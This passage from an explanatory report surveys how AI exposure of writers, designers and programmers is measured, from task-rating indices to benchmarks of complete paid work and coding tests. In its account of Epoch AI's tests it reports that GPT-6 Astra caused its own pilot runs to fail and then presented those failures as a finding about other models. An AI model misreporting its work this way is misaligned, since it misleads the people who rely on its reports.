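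Scores also depend on which company made the model. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared three models on 114 tasks. Scores from the two Anthropic models had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with scores from an OpenAI model, so comparing models from the same company overstates reliability. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that models disagreed mostly on administrative and clerical tasks, and that older models gave average scores about 0.1 lower than their successors.

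Some studies, however, have found that raters largely agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) assesses how far AI could learn a job through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success. The task scores from its three raters, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, and the raters' average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. They also agreed on more than 93 per cent of the separate decisions about whether physical work rules a task out. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated Chinese job advertisements. The reliability of a single model's exposure ratings was 0.81 out of 1, and averaging all fourteen raised it above 0.95.

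Disagreement as large as Yin and colleagues found is therefore avoidable. A more precise question probably helps, and newer models may too, but *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* changed both at once and cannot separate their effects. Averaging across companies' models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but does not correct a mistake they all share, such as overrating work that looks good in a written description. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends publishing the range of estimates from different methods instead of one number.

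### From task ratings to an occupation's score

An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task ratings:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The rating *s* of a task is 1 if the task is directly exposed and 0 if it is not exposed. A software-dependent task gets a value between the two, called δ (delta). The weight *w* is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one. Eloundou and colleagues publish three measures that differ only in δ:

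- α (alpha) sets δ to 0 and so counts only direct exposure.
- β (beta) sets δ to 0.5, which is the middle measure.
- ζ (zeta) sets δ to 1 and counts software-dependent exposure in full.

Take an invented graphic designer with five core tasks and two supplemental ones. The weights add up to 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12. One core task and one supplemental task are directly exposed, with a combined weight of 3. Three core tasks are software-dependent, with a combined weight of 6. The remaining core task and supplemental task are not exposed. The three scores are:

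- α = 3 / 12 = 0.25
- β = (3 + 0.5 × 6) / 12 = 0.50
- ζ = (3 + 6) / 12 = 0.75

The same task ratings make a designer a quarter, half or three-quarters exposed, depending on the measure, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

The middle measure is halfway between the other two, so any one can be calculated from the other two. Writers and authors score 82.5 per cent on the middle measure and 100 per cent on the one that counts software in full, so their direct exposure is 65 per cent. Human raters thought that an early-2023 chatbot could halve the time needed for about two-thirds of a writer's listed tasks, and that additional software could do the same for the rest.

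Those figures for writers give every task equal weight, as Eloundou and colleagues do in some of their results. For the invented designer, equal weights would change the scores only slightly, to 0.29, 0.50 and 0.71. The researchers also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, which made no significant difference to their findings. They concede, though, that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

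Weighting by working time can change the score much more. Suppose the designer spends 40 per cent of the week on the one unexposed core task, say meetings with clients. The software-dependent tasks take 15 per cent each, the directly exposed core task takes 10 per cent, the exposed supplemental task takes 2 per cent, and the other supplemental task takes 3 per cent. The middle score falls from 0.50 to about 0.35. O*NET does not record hours, so researchers have to estimate them from survey answers about how often workers do each task or, in Anthropic's index, by asking Claude.

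A score for an occupation also hides differences between the people in it. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a British survey in which workers report their own tasks, so a designer who does mostly production work can have a different score from one who does mostly client work. Its scores are not comparable with the American ones, because it counts a task as exposed if a language model would save a quarter of the time, while the American rubric requires half.

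### How much to count software that nobody has built

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much depends on δ. They had seven language models from six developers rate all 18,796 O*NET tasks. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other researchers can repeat the ratings. The rubric kept the threshold of halving the time a task takes, but described an AI agent of 2026, which can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

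Each model rated every task twice. In one round it was given little more than the task and the occupation. In the other it was also given relevant news and research passages and O*NET data on working conditions, and was told to divide the task into parts and judge it by the parts that take most of the time. Under that rule, a task that involves holding a meeting and writing notes counts as unexposed if AI can write the notes but the meeting itself takes most of the time.

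With this extra context, six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it rated 13.5 per cent that way. The newer models put only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks in the classes where exposure depends on further software or image capabilities, compared with 41.4 per cent for GPT-4. Part of the change comes from the rubric, since an agent with a browser no longer needs special software to look something up.

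The table shows how the number of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 changes with δ. The last column uses weights that Mouchel and colleagues chose to bring the ratings closer to records of what people use Claude for.

| Weight on software-dependent tasks (δ) | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, plain average | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
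| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With GPT-4's ratings, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom one. It changes less with the newer ratings because fewer tasks depend on δ. The choice of δ also determines whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023. The plain average of the new ratings gives more exposed workers than GPT-4's ratings when δ is 0.5 or lower, and fewer when it is 0.75 or higher.

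Researchers can check whether the software for a particular task now exists, so Mouchel and colleagues go slightly too far in calling δ a normative choice that no data can settle. But data cannot show how much future software should count for a given purpose. Someone planning next year's training courses might reasonably give it no weight, while someone advising a school-leaver on a career might give it a lot.

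Because of the 0.5 cut-off, a small change in an occupation's score can cause a large change in the number of workers counted as exposed. The invented designer scores exactly 0.50 and so does not count as exposed. If δ rose from 0.5 to 0.55, the score would be 0.525, and every worker in the occupation would count as exposed.

Giving the models extra context before they rated the tasks had almost as large an effect as δ. The plain average puts 69.0 million workers above 0.5 without the extra context and 39.0 million with it. Mouchel and colleagues added or removed all the extra context at once, so their results do not show whether the news passages, the working conditions or the rule about time made the difference.

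The fitted version is skewed towards models that give low ratings, because more than 90 per cent of tasks had no recorded Claude use. It gave about half the total weight to the most conservative model. It also lowered exposure proportionally more for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the plain average to anyone who wants to describe what AI can do.

Some occupations score very differently in the fitted version than they did in 2023. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. These revisions look sensible for work done live or in person, but no outside group of workers has checked the labels. The raters were also fairly small models assessing what much larger ones could do, so their ratings may be too cautious.

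### How BLS combines five sources

BLS avoids choosing one rater or one value of δ by combining its three theoretical sources with the two based on Claude and Copilot use. The theoretical sources are the scores of Felten and colleagues, those of Eloundou and colleagues, and a set by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who applied the Eloundou rubric with GPT-3.5 Turbo. BLS turns the five sources into a category in five steps:

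1. It matches each source's results to the 831 occupations in its employment projections.
2. It replaces each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations in the same source with a strictly lower score. A rank of 0.80 means that 80 per cent of them score lower. Eloundou and colleagues publish six sets of scores, three from people and three from GPT-4, so BLS ranks all six and takes the median.
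3. It estimates missing ranks from the other sources and from the broad group the occupation belongs to. This filled 211 of 4,155 places and affected 75 occupations.
4. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two observed ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 gets 0.85, and observed ranks of 0.60 and 0.80 give 0.70.
5. A clustering algorithm, which groups occupations whose pairs of numbers lie close together, sorts them into low, moderate, high and very high.

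Percentile ranks let BLS combine sources that use different units, and the median limits the influence of a single outlying source. But ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. Two occupations with almost equal scores can be far apart in rank if many others score between them. The clusters also depend on the full set of occupations, so an occupation near a boundary could change category because other occupations' scores changed.

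The five sources are less independent than they appear. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the Eloundou rubric, and Anthropic counts Claude use only for tasks that the Eloundou ratings treat as open to a speed-up. If the 2023 raters wrongly marked a design task as unexposed, that mistake could lower both numbers that determine the designer's category, because even daily use of Claude for the task would not raise the observed score.

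BLS notes that a language model's ratings depend on the particular model and prompt, and that the matching of occupations and the estimates for missing data can change an occupation's category. It also warns that the records of use may overrepresent early adopters and that a low category does not mean an occupation is safe from future technology.

### Scores for writers, designers and programmers

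The four indices in the table measure different things, so their percentages can be compared only within a row. The figure for web designers in the first row comes from Chicago Fed slides, and CBS News published the ten highest scores in Anthropic's index.

| Index | Writers | Designers | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: probability that computers could do the whole job | Unlikely, like other highly creative work | 4.2% for web and digital interface designers | Software expected to write code to a specification |
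| Eloundou and colleagues: share of tasks AI could do in half the time, by human ratings | 65% directly, 82.5% with software at half weight, 100% at full weight | Graphic designers among the five most variable occupations; web and digital interface designers 100% with software at full weight | Programming skill linked to direct exposure more strongly than any other skill |
| Anthropic: observed exposure from Claude use | Outside the top ten, so no higher than 47% | Outside the top ten, so no higher than 47% | 75%, the highest of all |
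| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*: average for the broad occupational group | Below computing and office work | Below computing and office work | Computing is the highest group |

In 2013 Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation, but ten years later human raters gave poets, lyricists and creative writers the third-highest direct exposure of any occupation, behind interpreters and survey researchers. The Chicago Fed's slides show a similar contrast for web and digital interface designers, who have an AI applicability score of 35 per cent and an older automation score of 4.2 per cent. The difference does not mean that their risk has risen eightfold, because the older score is the probability that a computer could do the entire job, while applicability measures how far AI can help with its activities. AI could halve the time a writer spends on every task without being able to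 do the whole job.

Whether writers or programmers rank higher depends on whose usage records a researcher uses. Singulariki's *AI exposure across work*, an unofficial site that republishes Microsoft's data, shows writers and authors in the top percentile for overlap with Copilot use. Programmers lead Anthropic's list partly because Claude's recorded use is concentrated in computing and other knowledge work.

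Graphic designers are the hardest of the three to score, partly because image work gets at most half weight on the middle measure. Suppose the invented designer's three software-dependent tasks all consist of making or editing pictures. If a rater decided that today's image generators need no further software, the designer's middle score would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the job had not changed.

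## Testing models on complete pieces of paid work

Most exposure scores are estimates based on one-sentence task descriptions. Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI more directly, by giving an agent a complete piece of professional work to do and comparing the result with what a professional produced or what an employer would accept.

A low test result is compatible with a high exposure score, because a task can count as exposed even if a worker has to correct the AI's output, while the tests assess the output without corrections. Suppose an agent lays out a twelve-page brochure correctly except that it leaves half the text off the last page. The brochure would fail the test, but the task would still count as exposed because a designer could fix that page in a few minutes.

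Whole projects are also harder than their parts because errors accumulate. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 85 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰). At 95 per cent per step, it gets all ten right about 60 per cent of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real steps are not independent and an agent can sometimes go back and repair a mistake. But it helps explain why agents can fail most of an occupation's projects even when its tasks look highly exposed, and why a modest improvement on each step can greatly increase the number of projects they complete.

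### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large jobs raise the averages.

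The projects lean towards design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with a client or team, and work that their viewing software could not show, such as back-end programming. They also found that O*NET's classification suited freelance work less well than Upwork's own. The resulting test is much more informative about designers than about programmers, and they deliberately gave writing and coding a smaller share than earlier tests did.

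Three people compare each result with the professional's version and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so they asked for an overall judgement instead. The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because judges who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

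In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, successfully completed 2.5 per cent of projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so they were mostly cheaper jobs.

Many of the failures were basic faults rather than matters of taste. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6 per cent of the results were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent included corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8 per cent had parts that contradicted each other, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. A result could have several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes included logos, advertisements, sound effects, written reports and code for interactive charts. AI could therefore already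 finish some work alone in all three trades in 2025, although the overall success rate was close to zero.

### From 2.5 to 15.8 per cent

In mid-2026, three models beat the previous best score of 4.2 per cent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3 per cent of projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 15.8 per cent.

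Some reports from the time, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent. According to The Decoder, this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would still have been 14.6 per cent.

The agents also had more time, software and feedback than in 2025. Each could spend up to 24 hours on a project, using a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and could revise its work after a second agent criticised it. In the original tests, the agents had one hour and little of the relevant software, as *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out. But more time and software cannot explain most of the rise, because Opus 4.5 already had major upgrades to both when it scored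 just under 4 per cent. The critic and Fable 5's larger budget may have contributed more.

That budget was up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a client who paid the full amount every time would spend about $950 for each acceptable result. This is an upper limit, since most projects should finish under budget, but it is more than the average of $633 for a professional's work. The client would also have to work out which results were acceptable.

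Fable 5 also led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July 2026. These scores predate Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably do better. Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects because the researchers keep the rest private to stop models from learning the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* entry in its benchmark directory "Not enough info".

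### The bathroom that was only a picture

One project begins with a scanned floor plan, photographs of the site and some measurements. The client wants a clean plan with dimensions, furniture options and photorealistic views of a redesigned bathroom. An architectural designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the views from it, so that the pictures match the measurements.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it supplied was a misshapen block with no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture might well have accepted the job. The fault would have become clear when the client asked for a view from the door, or when a builder needed to check whether the bath would fit.

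The Center for AI Safety uses this case to explain why it still pays people to judge the results. It had built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions of a project in the proper software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass mark so that it approved about 3 per cent of four earlier models' projects, close to the 3.3 per cent that people had approved. Then they tried it on two newer models:

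| Model | Approved by people | Approved by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The calibration failed on the models it was supposed to help evaluate. According to the Center for AI Safety, this happened because checking a project requires skill with professional software, which is where agents are weakest, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. Another possible reason is that newer models' work looks better on the surface, so more of its remaining faults are in places a careless judge won't check.

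The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated score can therefore show which of two models is better and still badly overstate how much of the work either could do.

### Single documents and spreadsheets

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) gives a far more favourable picture. OpenAI chose 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and had professionals write 30 tasks for each. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Other experts then did the tasks, and a third group compared their work with the AI's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took about an hour.

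A typical task requires one piece of work, such as an account manager's spreadsheet quotation for medical equipment or a government employee's reply to an email about a pension plan. Most tasks involve research and writing.

In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to the experts in nearly all sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. By February 2026, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the expert's on 60 per cent of tasks and called another 14 per cent a tie. Brand and Burnham add the two together, for a total of 74 per cent, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the expert. The combined figure is also the one most comparable to the Remote Labor Index's automation rate. At the time, the best agent passed on 4 per cent of that index's freelance projects.

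Newer models appear mainly in other organisations' versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranked that model first on GDPval-AA in June, with a score of 1932. GDPval-AA uses a model as the judge and compares models only with each other, not with human work, so the score doesn't measure how close Fable 5 is to a professional.

Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, compared models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended set of its own. Opus 5 scored 85.6 per cent on the public tasks and 62.9 per cent on the extended set, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 85.2 to 57.8. Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6 to 65.3, so it had the lowest public score of the five leading models but the highest extended score. Harder tasks could explain a general drop, but the change in order suggests another cause as well, perhaps that some of the models had learned from the public tasks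 or very similar ones. High scores on the public tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on a new assignment.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

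Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. An acceptable result would have to meet all of them, so Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. That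 mistake is worse than a missing requirement, because it would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two new ones in its title. None met the employee standard, although those two have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Epoch's standard is demanding. Many human employees would also have a first draft sent back, especially if they could not ask questions while writing it. The task set also excludes some of AI's successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay around 65 per cent while AI takes over more of the office's work.

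### Why the results differ so much

| Test | Work | What the AI receives | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | The brief and the necessary files | People judge it as good as the professional's and acceptable to a client | 15.8% of projects (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | Instructions and any necessary files | Experts judge it as good as another expert's, or better | 74% of tasks (February 2026) |
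| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks in five areas | About what a new employee would get | Every requirement for staff work | 65% of requirements on average (October 2026) |

The figures disagree partly because they use different units. Epoch's 65 per cent is the average share of requirements met, while the other two figures are shares of finished pieces that pass. Epoch's October result would be about zero by that second measure.

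The same work can pass or fail depending on the pass mark. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study in which AI reached a "minimally sufficient" grade of 7 on roughly 65 per cent of tasks in late 2025. Its chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50 per cent. A shop that needs only passable product descriptions could use much of the output that a luxury brand would reject.

The type of file a task requires also affects scores. GDPval's tasks mostly call for text and office files, which language models handle well, whereas a freelance project may require a 3D model, an animation and a soundtrack that fit together. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only what the job needs, but the models Epoch tested had to find the relevant information themselves. Brand and Burnham describe another test, APEX-Agents, that hides the necessary files among irrelevant ones. Its tasks in banking,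 consulting and law take an expert about two hours, compared with about seven for GDPval's, yet the best model scored only 30 per cent in February 2026. The irrelevant files don't fully explain the low score, because the test's developers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

Project length does not appear to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, although its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. In software, models tend to fail more often on jobs that take programmers longer, so researchers often summarise a model's ability as the length of job it can reliably finish. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the freelance projects and found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time people needed increased. There were too few successes to rule out a weak relationship, but the data show no sign of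 a strong one.

The likely reason is that the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for models. A skilled musician can write down a tune fairly quickly, and a video game tester may need only a few minutes to notice that a game is no fun, but current models cannot do either reliably. Yet they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. In the public sample, a freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model and five short animations of a pair of earbuds. Brand and Burnham think that such projects take long mainly because of their many fiddly details. Those hours reflect how slowly a person works with a mouse, and are a poor guide to how hard the job is for a machine. The automation rate therefore cannot be converted into a share of working hours.

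### What a perfect score would leave open

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could succeed on every one of their projects and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. For a designer, that work includes talking to the client.

The test also removes some of the difficulty from the work it does include. The freelancer who supplied each brief had already completed the project and knew what information it required, and reviewers then checked that nothing was missing. Real clients often leave out files, make vague requests such as "more modern", and change their minds when they see the first version. Brand and Burnham make a similar point about GDPval and APEX-Agents, which also give the AI one fixed set of instructions and leave out the company's other policies, plans and projects.

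At least one of these simplifications puts the AI at a disadvantage. Agents in these tests get no client feedback, whereas a freelancer who misreads a brief usually hears from the client and can try again. With one round of feedback, some of the failed projects would presumably pass.

Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached near-perfect scores, professional jobs would change but not disappear, much as programming has changed with coding agents. AI would do more of the work, and people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking it. The labour saved depends on how long the checking takes. The human judges of the freelance projects took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client who hired only an AI would not have.

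## Writing and programming tasks that remain hard for language models

Tests of particular skills show which parts of the work a model gets wrong, which a pass rate for whole projects does not. The results for writing and programming are very uneven. Models can now closely imitate a known author and fix most clearly described bugs. They still do badly when they have to keep changing a program to meet new requirements, or when the person asking has standards that the request doesn't mention.

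### Style and voice in short passages

Whether AI can write in a distinct voice depends heavily on how it learns that voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, from a prompt that specified the content. Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, unlabelled, and chose the better one for style and for quality.

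*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that expert readers chose the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of cases when the models worked only from instructions and a few examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI excerpt 62 per cent of the time. The two papers share a design, a list of authors and the number of expert judges, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

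Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that experts would choose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74 per cent of the time for its imitation of style, but only 58 per cent of the time for quality. General readers with a college education judged the models' writing more favourably. For quality, they chose the prompted models' excerpts 50 to 62 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 70 per cent of the time. They agreed little with each other, so any one reader's choice was difficult to predict.

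Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the two groups also gave different reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts considered the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how the imagery and syntax served the passage. Much of what the experts disliked in the prompted excerpts was recognisably AI style, including frequent clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of these features. A commercial AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

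The comparison disadvantaged the human writers in one respect, because they had to write in another author's style, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. The result therefore does not show that AI would beat these writers at their own work or that it could develop a new voice. It is more relevant to commercial writing, where copywriters often have to imitate a company's existing voice. The amount of training text made little difference, but even the smallest set was one author's complete works, which is more text than most brands could supply.

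### Long texts, reporting and clients

A novel of 100,000 words is more than 200 times as long as those excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet keep plot, theme and quality together over thousands of words without human steering, and that it was "merely a matter of time" before they could. They gave this as a reason for testing short excerpts, but did not test the claim itself. Models have since become able to handle much longer texts, so the limit they described may be out of date. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3 per cent of what the human writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, but this excludes the work of turning the raw text into a book.

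Length is a problem in factual writing because one invented detail can spoil an otherwise sound article. Suppose a feature contains 80 checkable statements and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 45 per cent of such articles will contain no errors. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 92 per cent will. Human writers make mistakes too, which is why some magazines employ fact-checkers, but errors of interpretation are harder to catch than wrong dates. In Epoch AI's October 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding. A fact-checker could have confirmed the number without noticing that the interpretation was wrong.

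The blind comparisons supplied the content of every passage in advance, whereas a reporter has to find it. Models can search published material, draft questions and summarise transcripts, but original reporting often depends on whether someone will share information that nobody has written down. That person may want to know who is asking, whether their name will be kept secret, and who will be accountable for the story. A model would need sources to talk to it however well it wrote, so tests of prose can't show how much of this work AI could do.

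Editing to a client's unstated wishes is closer to what researchers have tested, because a client's taste resembles a style. The prompted models had examples of the author's writing and still did not satisfy the experts. Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart in Epoch AI's tests was a similar failure. Both cases suggest that models are weak at inferring a standard from examples, although the first involves models from 2024 and the second a chart. Fine-tuning overcame this problem for famous authors, but it may not work for a new client who can supply only a few old brochures.

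### Bugs and features with clear instructions

Well-described bugs are now rarely hard for language models to fix. The standard test, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real bugs from 12 popular Python projects. The model reads a description, changes the code and succeeds if the automated tests pass. In early 2025 the best models solved 40 to 52 per cent, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0 per cent by June 2026. Epoch AI cautions that most of these bugs are simple, and that models may have seen these well-known projects in training.

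Models also do well on less familiar work:

- In June 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 70 per cent of the problems in DeepSWE, which asks for new features in real projects and does not take its tasks from existing solutions, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.
- Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites.
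- On a set of realistic tasks in the Kotlin programming language, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.3 per cent in November, according to Kotlin's own leaderboard.

Some very long jobs are now feasible as well. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch with a score of 56 per cent, but no model could rebuild the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

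METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can finish, measured by how long people take to do them, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Estimates of these human times are often rough. METR (2026) noted in a January update that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

It is harder to judge how well models handle large old codebases. In Vals AI's *Code Migration*, models rewrite working programs in another language, which is one way of dealing with an ageing system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score in October 2026, 69.8 per cent. Each test cost about $76 and took more than three hours. In this test, the original program shows what the new one should do, but in a thirty-year-old accounts system, nobody may remember which odd behaviours are bugs and which ones the auditors asked for.

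### Standards that the request leaves out

A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into its code, may reject a fix that passes every automated test. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human fixes. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

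The maintainers' complaints included wordy code, code that ignored the project's conventions, changes that broke something else, and some fixes that did not solve the problem. METR does not treat these faults as a fixed limit on AI's abilities, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions would probably have prevented many of them. The models are also fairly old, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

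Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tested a newer generation of models on the same question. They had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and specify what would make them reject a solution. The instructions are short, so the model has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would. Any solution with a fault serious enough for rejection scores zero. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on the full set but 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent and gains if customers think ordinary tests are too easy.

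Such a fault can look small. In one of their tasks, the model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For long warnings, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there.

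Senior SWE-Bench measures the same gap by giving each model two scores. The basic score counts solutions that pass the tests, while the "tasteful" score also requires lean code that follows the project's practices. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.1 per cent on the basic measure and 34.7 per cent on the tasteful one, as Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*. By early November, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the best tasteful score to 39.3 per cent, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*.

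The tasteful scores need care because two language models judge the quality and because the scores depend on the details of the test. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a tasteful score of 15.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Three weeks later the same model scored 29.5 per cent, after changes to the judges, the number of trials and the tasks. The new judges were slightly stricter, so they cannot explain the rise. A task that one leading model fails is also often one that another can solve. Each of the top three solved 33 of the 95 tasks tastefully, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 were solved by at least one.

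### Design choices whose cost appears later

Most coding tests end when the program works, so a poor design doesn't lower the model's score. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from a description, then has to extend its own code as new requirements arrive in stages. One program searches source code, at first only in Python. The next stage adds two more languages and the last adds another three, so an agent that designed every part of the program to handle only Python has a lot to rewrite.

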